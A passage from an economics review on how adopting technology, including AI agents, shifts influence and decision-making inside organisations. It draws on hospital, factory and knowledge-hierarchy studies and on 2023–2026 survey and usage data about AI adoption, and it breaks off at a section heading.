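Burkhardt and Brass argued that the first people to adopt a technology gain influence within an institution, so adoption redistributes influence if those people were less powerful and concentrates it further if they were already powerful.

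Suppose early adopters always gain 0.25 points more than everyone else, as they did at the agency. Junior staff have an average influence of 2.2 and senior staff 3.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1.0 to 0.75 if the junior staff adopt first, and grows to 1.25 if the senior staff do. The agency's results can't be used to test this, because its early adopters were as influential as the rest when the study began.

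The second case currently looks more likely for AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 28,007 European employees, those with more say in their organisation's decisions are more likely to use generative AI.

Influential people can also affect whether a tool spreads. Tucker (2008), in *Identifying Formal and Informal Influence in Technology Adoption with Network Externalities*, followed the introduction of video messaging at an investment bank with 2,118 employees. When managers or people who linked otherwise separate groups adopted it, others followed. Adoption by ordinary workers had a negligible effect. Video messaging is useless to someone whose contacts don't have it, so junior staff could hardly have shifted influence by using it first.

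By contrast, one person can get a lot out of an office database or an AI agent even if nobody else uses it, so junior employees can start using it first if their employer gives them access. If managers give the first licences to other managers, the technology is more likely to reinforce the influence managers already have.

### The same scanner in two hospitals

Another well-known study from the period, Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), recorded who made decisions rather than who had a reputation for influence. It compared two Massachusetts hospitals that had installed identical CT scanners, which use X-rays to produce images of slices through the body. Barley watched the radiology departments before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months after they came into use. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*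 (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the study in detail and builds a model from it.

In both hospitals, technologists ran the scanner and radiologists, who are doctors, interpreted the images. The radiologists outranked the technologists and could tell them how to carry out a scan.

The hospital that Barley called Suburban started with one radiologist who knew CT, two technologists who had used it before and two who had not. The radiologist made most of the operating decisions at first, but within three weeks he was giving the technologists more discretion. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the unit. The technologists now knew more about the scanner than the doctors did. They taught the doctors discreetly and sometimes told them what a scan showed. The doctors were anxious about making a serious mistake and unused to looking ignorant,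 which sometimes made them hostile. They eventually retreated to their office, and the technologists made the routine decisions without them.

Urban, the other hospital, started with an experienced radiologist from outside, another who had kept up with the research, and eight technologists who had worked only with other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders, usually without explaining them. They sometimes contradicted themselves, and they took over the controls. The technologists could see no logic in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next. The doctors concluded that the technologists weren't trying to learn, and controlled them more tightly. After four weeks the doctors tried staying out of the scanning area to make the technologists more independent, but the technologists came to their office with questions, and two weeks later the doctors were back.

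The technologists at Urban began to make an appreciable share of operating decisions only after radiologists without CT experience joined the rotation. By then, the hospital had also moved out the four technologists the doctors considered least competent. Even then, the doctors stayed in the room and guided the scans.

Barley attributed the difference between the hospitals to their particular histories and to how expertise was distributed between doctors and technologists. This supports the idea that influence goes to people who can resolve uncertainty, and adds that their influence depends on how much they know compared with the people above them. Suburban's technologists gained most of their freedom when the hospital brought in doctors who knew less, not because they had suddenly learned more themselves. Whoever drew up the staff rota had a large effect on who made the decisions, probably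 without intending to.

The statistics behind Barley's comparison are less secure than his observations. He plotted how the share of operating decisions made by doctors changed over time, and concluded that the two departments had decentralised at different rates and through different numbers of phases. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, reanalysed the data with a curve instead of a straight line, a standard transformation for percentages, and fewer variables to mark separate phases. He found no difference in either the rate or the number of phases. This weakens the popular lesson that the same machine can have opposite effects on similar organisations. It does not contradict the link with expertise, because technologists in both hospitals took on more decisions after the arrival of doctors who didn't know the scanner.

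Black and colleagues turned Barley's account into a simulation in which doctors and technologists gain knowledge as they work, and what they know affects who does what next. In the simulation, the benefits of the scanner came fastest when the two groups were similarly skilled at operating it. If that also holds for other tools, the conditions that give one group the most influence are bad for the organisation as a whole. Managers then have a reason to spread the knowledge, which would reduce the early adopters' advantage.

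### Tools that are easy to learn or spread within months

If early adopters gain influence because colleagues need their help, they should gain little from a tool that anyone can learn in an afternoon. Few people will have questions, and almost anyone can answer them. The advantage should also fade sooner when a tool spreads quickly, because as more people learn to use it, fewer may need help and more can give it.

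The logistic curve gives a rough idea of how much shorter. If everyone eventually adopts, the number of non-adopters for each adopter is

(1 − P)/P = e^(−r(t − t₀))

where P is the share that has adopted. At the agency, 17 early adopters among 81 employees meant almost four other people for each of them. Once half the staff have adopted, there is only one. The ratio halves every ln 2/r years, which is about 16 per cent of the time that adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent. If that takes ten years, the ratio halves every 19 months. If it takes one year, it halves every eight weeks, and an employee who learns the tool first has little time to become the person everyone consults.

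This calculation treats every user as able to help others, which is often wrong. Everyone can have a tool within months and still take years to learn to use it well, and this may happen with AI agents. Most people can type an instruction, but it is harder to notice that a plausible result is wrong, or to judge which records an agent should be allowed to change. Employees with these skills may stay scarce long after everyone has a licence. Frequent updates could also prolong their advantage, because users may need help again with each new version. But an agent can explain its own features and help to correct a failed attempt, so users may need to ask their colleagues less often than the agency's staff did.

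Whom colleagues copy may also affect how an early adopter loses the advantage. In *Social-Interaction Effects Following a Technological Change*, Burkhardt (1994) tracked how beliefs and behaviour spread among employees after their organisation changed its technology. An employee's direct contacts mainly affected how confident she felt about mastering the new technology. Her attitudes and behaviour depended more on co-workers in a similar position in the network, such as another analyst who served the same managers, even if the two rarely spoke.

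If AI agents spread in the same way, the people who follow the first analyst to use one will mainly be other analysts. They are the people who could most easily replace her, so she may soon lose her advantage over them. The managers who depend on her work may take longer to learn the tool, and analysts as a group could have more influence over them in the meantime. The agency study can't show how long such a lead lasts, because it ended after 15 months and compared early adopters only with everyone else.

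## Company software and networks: which decisions moved up and which moved down

The software that manufacturers installed in the 1990s and 2000s reached every level of the company, whereas the CT scanners went to one department in each hospital. The software's effect on influence therefore depended less on who got it first than on what it made easier. Economists expected databases and design programs to move decisions down the hierarchy, because they helped people find answers themselves, and networks to move decisions up, because they made it quicker to ask someone else. A survey of about a thousand factories largely supports these predictions.

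### The firm as a knowledge hierarchy

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains managers as a way to reduce the amount of learning a firm needs. Inside a firm, it is often unclear who can solve a problem, whereas someone with toothache knows to see a dentist. Training everyone to solve everything would be expensive, so workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to a few specialists. In this knowledge hierarchy, the specialists are the managers, and their job is to answer questions rather than supervise or motivate anybody.

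Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each meet 10 problems a day. They solve 70 per cent themselves and pass the other 300 up to managers. If a manager can handle 60 a day, the firm needs five managers. A new tool then lets the workers solve 91 per cent, so only 90 problems go up and 1.5 managers are enough. The share that workers solve has risen by less than a third, but the firm needs 70 per cent fewer managers, because managers handle only the problems that workers can't solve. Each full-time manager now answers questions from about 67 workers instead of 20.

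### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

The firm must also choose which problems its workers should learn to solve. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses a simplified version of the model to show how technology affects this choice.

Suppose each worker meets a certain problem once a week, and a manager takes eight minutes to answer a question about it. If her time costs a dollar a minute, asking her costs $8 a week per worker. Training the worker to solve the problem, and keeping that knowledge up to date, costs $10 a week, so the firm leaves the decision to the manager. If a searchable database cuts the $10 to $5, letting the worker decide becomes cheaper. If a company network then cuts the conversation with the manager to four minutes, asking her costs $4, and the firm moves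 the decision back to her.

In general, the firm trains its workers on the most common problems first, and stops when

a = h · f(z) · M

Here z is the last problem the workers learn, f(z) is how often it comes up, a is the cost of learning it, h is the manager's time per question and M is the cost of that time. When a falls, teaching workers to solve rarer problems becomes worthwhile, so they make more decisions. When h falls, workers learn only the more common problems, so managers make more decisions.

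Cheaper communication could either raise or lower the number of managers. If each question takes half as long, 2.5 managers can answer the original 300. But the firm will also train its workers less. If workers solve half of their problems themselves, they pass 500 to managers, and the firm needs about four managers. If they solve 30 per cent, they pass on 700, and the firm needs nearly six managers, more than it had at the start.

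Bloom and colleagues give examples of decisions moving both up and down. Ambassadors could once decide on war and peace because communicating with their government at home was so hard. Now ministers can tell them what to do. Nurses, by contrast, can use new technology to diagnose many complaints that previously required a doctor.

### A test in eight countries

Bloom and colleagues tested these predictions by combining a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers with a market research company's records of the technology firms used. The two sources overlapped for 950 manufacturing firms in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden. The median plant had about 150 employees.

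Interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They scored the last three decisions from 1 (headquarters decides everything) to 5 (the plant manager does). Each manager's autonomy was measured as the average of all four answers, put on a common scale. For the shop floor, interviewers asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and allocated tasks. Workers counted as autonomous only if they mostly decided both, which was true in under 8 per cent of firms. The questions were about real authority rather than official rights, but plant managers may have overstated their own.

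The study covered three technologies. Planning software (enterprise resource planning) puts a company's orders, stocks, production and finances in one database. If a supplier's factory burns down, a plant manager can use it to see which orders are at risk and find a replacement. Design software (computer-aided design and manufacturing) helps engineers and machinists solve production problems. Company networks connect a firm's sites, which makes it easier to consult headquarters.

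| Technology | Outcome | Difference from similar firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Plant manager's autonomy | 0.19 standard deviations higher |
| Company network | Plant manager's autonomy | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Design software | Chance that workers are autonomous | 10 percentage points higher |
| Company network | Chance that workers are autonomous | 4 points lower, not statistically significant |
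| Design software | People reporting directly to the plant manager | 28% more |
| Company network | People reporting directly to the plant manager | 2% fewer, not statistically significant |

Wherever the model makes a prediction, the difference is in the predicted direction, but the differences are modest and imprecise. An increase of 0.19 standard deviations would move a plant manager from the middle of the ranking to above about 58 per cent of the others, and the margin of error runs from 0.02 to 0.36. The results for design software are the least reliable, because only about 18 of the 614 firms (3 per cent) in the comparison of workers' autonomy used it.

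On these estimates, plant managers in a firm with both planning software and networks would have about as much say as those in a firm with neither, because the two effects almost exactly cancel out. The number of computers per employee had no clear relationship with autonomy in this study, so a researcher who counted only computers could have concluded that technology made no difference.

### Did the technology cause the difference?

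The study compared different firms rather than the same firms before and after they adopted the technology, and firms chose which technology to adopt. A company that already trusted its plant managers may have been more willing to buy them planning software.

The opposite results for planning software and networks make some other explanations less likely. Good management, for example, could not easily explain why autonomy was higher with planning software but lower with a network, because firms with one were more likely to have the other. Both technologies should have moved decisions down if their main effect were to help plants coordinate with each other, and up if it were to give headquarters better information about the plants.

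However, planning software may have led to delegation for a different reason. It shows headquarters how well each plant is doing, and superiors may be more willing to delegate decisions when they can judge the results. Bloom and colleagues checked whether plant managers' bonuses could explain the findings, and the estimates hardly changed, but they admit that the test was crude. They also cite a survey of IT managers at 431 German and Polish firms, who rated their agreement with statements about planning software from 1 to 5. The average was 3.8 for the statement that it gave top management better information and 2.8 for the statement that it sped up communication from top management to employees. Bloom and colleagues take this as evidence that the software mainly makes information easier to get, but headquarters may also delegate more when it can see how plants are performing, which would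 fit the same survey results.

To test for cause and effect, they looked for something that influenced which software firms bought but had no direct effect on who made decisions. They used distance from Walldorf, Germany, the headquarters of SAP, the leading supplier of planning software. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to use such software, and doubling the distance reduced the probability by about 16 percentage points. They then used only the differences in adoption that distance could explain, and estimated that planning software increased plant managers' autonomy by 1.9 standard deviations, ten times as much as in the simple comparison. This would move an average plant manager into the top 3 per cent for autonomy, which is hard to believe. The estimate came from only 161 firms, and distance was a weak predictor of adoption. A similar analysis based on the price of network connections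 suggested that networks greatly reduced autonomy, but it was even less precise. These analyses give some support for the direction of the effects, but their estimates of the size are unreliable.

### Computers, skills and delegation

Other research suggests that the effect of computers depends on what else a firm changes. Using data on American firms, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) found in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* that computers, reorganised work, and new products and services were each more valuable in combination with the others. In the reorganised firms, line workers had broader responsibilities, people lower down made more of the decisions, and more teams managed themselves. They also found that both computers and this kind of organisation were more valuable with skilled workers. Managers in their survey believed that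 computers had increased both workers' autonomy and the skills workers needed.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the factory survey, which found no clear relationship between computers and autonomy in European and American plants. A firm can buy computers without reorganising, and it has less reason to delegate if its workers lack the skills to decide well. The survey also found that plant managers had more autonomy where staff were better educated, with an increase of about 0.07 standard deviations when the share of graduates doubled. Both studies show more clearly which practices go together than which came first.

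### What changes when software can solve the problem

AI agents can lower both costs in the model. An insurance firm's agent can find the rule that a claims handler needs, and it can reduce her file to a short question that a manager can answer in seconds. In the equation, who decides depends on how much one cost falls relative to the other. If an agent halves both, workers and managers keep making the same decisions, but the firm in the example needs only 2.5 managers instead of five. So a firm that cuts managers has not necessarily given its workers more say.

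Unlike planning software, agents can also solve many problems themselves. Suppose the 100 workers consult an agent when they are stuck, and it solves 210 of the 300 problems they would have passed up, so only 90 reach the managers. The workers appear to make 910 decisions a day, but 210 of those depend on advice they may be unable to judge.

If the firm instead lets the agent handle the 600 easiest problems alone, the workers have only 100 left to solve, and the managers still have 300. The managers' share of the decisions that people make rises from 30 to 75 per cent, without any change in what they do.

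### Agents that act alone and agents that only advise

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a model of an economy-wide knowledge hierarchy in which people can change roles. People who know less do routine work, and those who know more become "solvers", who help with problems the others cannot handle. In the model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, and computing power is plentiful enough that human time is the main constraint. Autonomous agents can do routine work or help other workers, while non-autonomous agents can only give advice.

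The number of workers that one solver can help is

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

where z is the share of problems each worker can solve alone, and h is the share of the solver's working time that each question takes. If h is one half, a solver can help about 3.5 workers who each solve 42.5 per cent of their problems, or 13 who each solve 85 per cent. More capable workers let an expert apply her knowledge to more problems, and it doesn't matter whether they are people or AI agents.

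Ide and Talamàs plot an example in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and h is one half. They compare "basic" AI, which can solve 42.5 per cent of problems, with "advanced" AI, which can solve 85 per cent. The results below come from solving their equations for this example, with the value of one completed piece of work set to 1.

| | People working as solvers | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable |
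|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI that only advises | 19% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Basic AI that can act alone | 47% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI that only advises | 2% | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Advanced AI that can act alone | 15% | 0.43 | 2.00 |

When basic AI can act alone, it takes over routine work, and the most knowledgeable people switch to supervising it. Others move up to replace them in helping human workers with problems those workers can't solve themselves. The least knowledgeable workers lose out because they now compete with AI and get help from people who know less than those who helped them before. If the same AI can only advise, these workers benefit from its help without competing with it.

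Advanced AI reduces the number of human solvers whether it only advises or can also act alone. When it only advises, most people can get the answers they need from it and very few still need a human expert, so the most knowledgeable people earn less than they did without AI. When it can also act alone, they earn more than they did without AI, because they can use it for routine work.

Total output is always higher when AI can act alone, so limiting agents to advice would reduce both inequality and output. However, the most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI only if they still know more than it does. Ide and Talamàs show that if autonomous AI can solve every problem, these people lose as well.

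People also gain influence by solving problems for others, as the early adopters at the federal agency may have found. Basic agents that act alone would greatly increase the number of solvers, although in this example almost two thirds of them would be supervising AI rather than helping people. With advanced agents, there would be fewer people whom others need to consult.

Whether an agent counts as basic or advanced depends on how much the people around it know. Ide and Talamàs note that the same AI could be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, where people need less knowledge to become solvers. The same may be true of departments. If a company gives every department the same autonomous agent, the agent might know more than the call centre's supervisors but less than the junior lawyers. Some supervisors would then move into routine work, and some junior lawyers would move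 to harder problems.

The model leaves out several things that affect who decides in practice. It assumes that everyone shares the same goal and knows how much the others know. It also ranks all problems on a single scale of difficulty, so an agent that can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. Real AI systems sometimes solve hard problems and fail at easy ones. People therefore have to check the agents' work even on routine tasks, and an expert can supervise fewer agents than the model implies.

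AI does not necessarily remove layers of management either. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) present another theoretical model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. In it, the hierarchy becomes flatter only if the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs, including the cost of risk. That may not be possible if managers also do work that agents cannot take over.

### Early evidence on AI

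Some early evidence fits the distinction between AI that advises and AI that does the work. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of customer support at a large company, where an AI assistant made less skilled staff considerably more productive but had little effect on experienced staff. They also cite a study which found that, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of advertisements fell for office jobs that required little knowledge and rose for jobs that required more, such as executive positions. The model predicts this if firms expected AI to do basic work, but interest rates were also rising and may have affected hiring.

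Anecdotal evidence also suggests that people's roles are changing. In investment banks, junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI has taken over tasks that used to involve them. In a 2022 survey of merger lawyers, juniors were spending less time reviewing documents and more time on legal analysis and clients. Both changes fit the model's predictions for basic AI that can act alone, but neither source measured who made decisions.

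A more recent study, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,764 organisations six months after they adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones. This is consistent with the European finding that employees with more say are more likely to use AI, because that survey measured whether people used it at all rather than how much.

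If junior employees are using ChatGPT to answer questions they would have taken to a manager, the knowledge hierarchy predicts that decisions will move down. But they may instead be using it to prepare more drafts for the manager to approve. Message counts would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask questions like those in the 2006 factory survey both before and after an organisation adopts AI, such as how much an employee can spend without permission.

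## How many organisations use AI agents: surveys and usage records, 2023 to 2026

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States at the end of 2025 ranged from 18 to 78 per cent. They measured different things: the share of firms using AI, the share of workers using it, or the share of workers whose employers used it. Most also covered every kind of AI, so even a precise figure would give little information about agents. Suppliers' records of how customers used their products are better evidence of depth of use, but only for those products.

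### The Census Bureau's survey

The largest survey is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million non-farm businesses with employees and splits them into six groups. It sends questions to a different group every two weeks, so each business receives them every twelve weeks for a year. Since September 2023, the Bureau has asked whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months.

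About 117,000 businesses replied in the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added a longer set of questions about AI. The response rate was around 10 per cent, down from about 16 per cent two years earlier. With so many replies, chance hardly affects the national figure, but the figure could still be wrong if businesses that use AI are more or less likely to reply than others. For example, if 18 per cent of those that replied use AI, the true share would be about 10 per cent with users twice as likely to reply as other firms, and about 31 per cent with users half as likely. Statisticians can adjust for the size and industry of the missing firms, but not for managers who ignore the form because AI doesn't interest them. The trend is more reliable than the level, as long as the same kinds of firms keep replying.

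The Bureau has also changed the question. It first asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share rose to almost 18 per cent. Most of the increase came from the new wording. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could say no to the old question and yes to the new one, and the share of manufacturers saying yes rose from about 5 to 12 per cent.

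The consultancy Kent Applied tabulates the later results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Two weeks ending | Share of US firms that used AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 25 January 2026 | 18.9% |
| 5 April 2026 | 19.8% |
| 28 June 2026 | 21.7% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.0% (new wording) |

Since 19 October 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this used to be called AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The new wording followed an executive order by President Trump. The share of firms reporting use was 24.2 per cent in the first results under this wording, slightly lower than before, and 25.0 per cent in the second, so the change seems to have had little effect on the overall figure. However, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not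 Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that more firms now say they don't know.

Short runs of these data can mislead. Willison recalls a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, in which AI adoption among firms with at least 250 employees seemed to be falling, from around 14 to 12 per cent. By October 2026, about 40 per cent of such firms used AI. Much of the difference arises because the survey had begun asking a broader question, but the share had also risen from around 30 per cent in February, when the survey used the same wording as in October.

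Firms have recently predicted their own AI adoption accurately. In late 2025, over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper reported by TechInformed (2026). Firms were too optimistic in the third quarter of 2023, when they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25 per cent in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent.

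None of these figures counts agents separately. Until October 2026 the question gave "virtual agents" as an example of AI, alongside voice recognition and machine learning. A firm would therefore answer yes whether it had a simple customer service chatbot or let an agent handle its refunds. The longer set of questions doesn't seem to separate chatbots from agents either. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) describes new questions on business functions, AI techniques and employees' use of AI, but none on agents.

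### Which firms use AI, and for what

In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to 4 October 2026, large firms are the most likely to use AI, but the smallest firms are slightly more likely to use it than firms a little bigger.

| Employees | Share of firms that used AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

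AI use varies by industry at least as much as by firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used AI, compared with 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and about 14 per cent in retail. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share had reached 50 to 60 per cent by the previous winter.

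Among firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26, 57 per cent used it in three business functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Where employees used generative AI for their own tasks, the most common uses were writing or editing (85 per cent), looking for information or technical help (50 per cent) and analysing documents (47 per cent).

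Of the firms that used AI, 66 per cent said it only augmented tasks, meaning it helped people do them. Of those that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. These answers suggest that firms had handed over few decisions, but they don't rule out a shift in influence. If an AI system drafts the options for a new strategy and a director picks one, the firm would probably say AI had augmented her work, even if the system had much of the real authority. Strategy was the second most common function, so this could be happening in many firms.

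*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found some firms where employees used AI for their tasks although the firm had not adopted it in any function, and others where the firm had adopted it but employees didn't use it for their tasks. Firms that had put AI into more functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report that AI had reduced their employment. Once the researchers accounted for this, employees' own use had no significant link with job cuts. This fits the idea that jobs are at greater risk when managers plan a change than when employees pick up a tool themselves, but it is only a correlation, and it rests on the 2 per cent of users who reported any reduction.

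### Why other surveys give much higher figures

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census survey with two others that researchers ran at about the same time.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, December 2025 | Businesses | Firms that used AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Workers who used generative AI at work | 41% |
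| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives | Workers whose firm used AI | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives | Workers whose firm used large language models | 54% |

Allen thinks the differences probably arise mainly because the surveys count different units. Suppose an economy has ten firms. One employs 910 people and uses AI, and the other nine employ ten people each and don't use it. Then 10 per cent of firms use AI, but 91 per cent of workers are in a firm that does. The American economy is lopsided in the same way. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, and they use AI the most.

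However, the Census data show that this explains less than a quarter of the gap. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the same answers by employment, the share of firms using AI in a business function rose from 18 to 32 per cent. That figure and the executives' 78 per cent both measure the share of workers whose firm uses AI, but they are still 46 points apart.

Allen suggests several reasons why the Census survey finds less AI use than executives report. People who answer the Census survey may think it asks only about substantial use, as it originally did, while executives may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Some Census respondents also don't know whether their colleagues use AI. About 10 or 11 per cent said so at the end of 2025, but even if all of their firms used AI, the share of firms using it would be under 30 per cent.

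Many firms probably reported no AI use when some of their staff were using it. In the Census survey, firms employing 41 per cent of all workers said their staff used AI for tasks. In the survey of individuals, 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI at work. Both figures could be right only if practically everybody in those firms used it and nobody did anywhere else. The surveys don't cover exactly the same people, since the Census survey leaves out government. By March 2026, about 55 per cent of American workers said they had used AI for at least one of eleven tasks at work, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

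Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the gap between surveys of firms and surveys of individuals, because executives now report such high rates of use. But executives who take part in a survey about AI may know more about it than the person who fills in a government form. If so, the Census figure is a better guide to how many firms have deliberately adopted AI than to how many have employees who use it.

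The high figures also include much light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 per cent of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Among American workers in November 2025, 41 per cent used generative AI at work, and 12 per cent had used it every day in the past week.

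### Surveys that ask about agents

The consultancy McKinsey asks about agents in its survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share in smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent, so the gap grew from 5 to 18 percentage points.

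These are shares of respondents rather than of organisations, and each respondent decides what counts as "scaling". An executive may say yes when the IT department is giving agents to more of its programmers and the rest of the company has none. The growing gap between larger and smaller organisations is more convincing than the levels, because both groups answered the same question. The Census results for AI in general show a different pattern, with use rising among small firms too. The share of firms with up to four employees that used AI rose from under 20 per cent in the spring of 2026 to about 23 per cent by the autumn. Most of McKinsey's "smaller" organisations could be much larger than these firms, but the comparison suggests that small firms can start using some kind of AI more easily than they can put agents into everyday work.

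Programming is one of the main uses. About a fifth of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents that write software, rising to 31 per cent of respondents at large organisations. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build it with such agents. This could shift influence within a firm. A company that buys its accounting software can change the approval process only within the settings the supplier offers. If it builds the software instead, its staff can decide how approvals work, and the programmers who write it may have more say than the accountants who use it.

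Other consultancies' figures change much faster. KPMG's figure for agent adoption rose from 23 to 56 per cent in one quarter. The logistic formula can show how unusual this is. If everyone eventually adopts agents, any two points on the curve give the growth rate, and therefore the time adoption would take to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

| What the figure measures | Change | Years from 10% to 90% at that speed |
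|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI (Census) | 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks | 8.7 |
| American workers using generative AI at work | 31.0% to 40.7% in a year | 10.4 |
| Large organisations scaling agents (McKinsey) | 27% to 40% in a year | 7.5 |
| Adoption of agents (KPMG) | 23% to 56% in a quarter | 0.8 |

The first three figures are fairly close, although they come from different people answering different questions. KPMG's figures would mean that the share of organisations using agents could rise from a tenth to nine tenths in about nine months. More likely, different people answered the second survey, or respondents had changed their minds about what counts as an agent, so this single jump is very weak evidence of how fast organisations adopt agents.

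The calculation is rough because nobody knows what share of firms will eventually use AI. If only half of American firms ever do, the Census figure falls from 8.7 to 6.4 years. The curve also can't predict a change in the speed of adoption, such as one that might follow a much better product.

### What usage records add

Payment and usage records don't depend on anyone's memory. Ramp, which handles other firms' spending, counts how many of its customers pay for AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half did in September 2026, about twice the share in the Census survey. But Ramp's customers may not resemble other firms, and its index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. The index also counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm where everyone uses AI all day.

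Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI's records to measure how much organisations used ChatGPT Enterprise. The number of output tokens customers generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had joined by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. For every token generated in June, customers generated about six more in March, about three of them from existing customers. So roughly half of the growth came from new customers and half from deeper use by existing ones, which a survey that only counts adopters would miss.

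Use, measured in output tokens, began growing faster in early 2026 among old and new customers at the same time. This suggests that something changed for all of them, perhaps the product itself. If the cause had been organisations learning to use the product, growth should have sped up in each group after a similar number of months as a customer. However, the token count would also rise if the model gave longer answers, even if customers used it no more than before.

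Among American public companies, those that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were much larger than those that didn't. The median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the others, and nearly eleven times the revenue. Among adopters, though, larger firms used it less per employee. Adopters had also spent more per employee on administration and sales in earlier years, which the researchers treat as a sign that a firm has skilled managers and good procedures. This would fit the history of electric motors, which brought benefits only after factories had reorganised. But the link between earlier spending and adoption was weaker, and not statistically significant, when the researchers left out technology firms and others that do a lot of research.

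Managers and directors made up about 24 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users at the average firm, and early-career staff about 7 per cent. But early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm. The researchers didn't know how many people held each kind of job, so they couldn't tell whether early-career staff were more likely than managers to use ChatGPT.

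The study also covers only OpenAI's customers, so a company in the "non-adopter" group could be using a competitor's product. It leaves out the personal accounts of customers' staff. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors. Most importantly for the spread of agents, nearly all the output came from ordinary chat rather than Codex, OpenAI's agent. The study shows that organisations can quickly make more use of an AI product they already have, but not that they let it carry out work alone.

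The best records of agent use come from programming. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. By 21 February 2026, about 12 per cent of the projects contained files that agents use, such as written instructions. Also counting the labels that agents leave on code changes raised the estimate of adoption to 22.2 per cent, with a high estimate of 28.7 per cent. Adoption had grown rapidly since March 2025. It was most common in younger projects, but otherwise large and mature projects had adopted agents about as often as small and new ones.

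These estimates could be too low, because users can switch off the labels and some agents leave few traces. They could also overstate regular use, because a project counts even if it has only one old trace. The study counts projects rather than organisations, and one company may have hundreds of projects, while many other projects belong to a single person. The study shows that agents spread quickly where programmers could choose their own tools, which many employees of banks and hospitals can't do.

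It also found that the changes people made with agents were larger than those they made alone, and that many of the agent-assisted changes added features or fixed bugs. A sizeable share of the projects that had adopted agents used them pervasively.

### What slows firms that already have access

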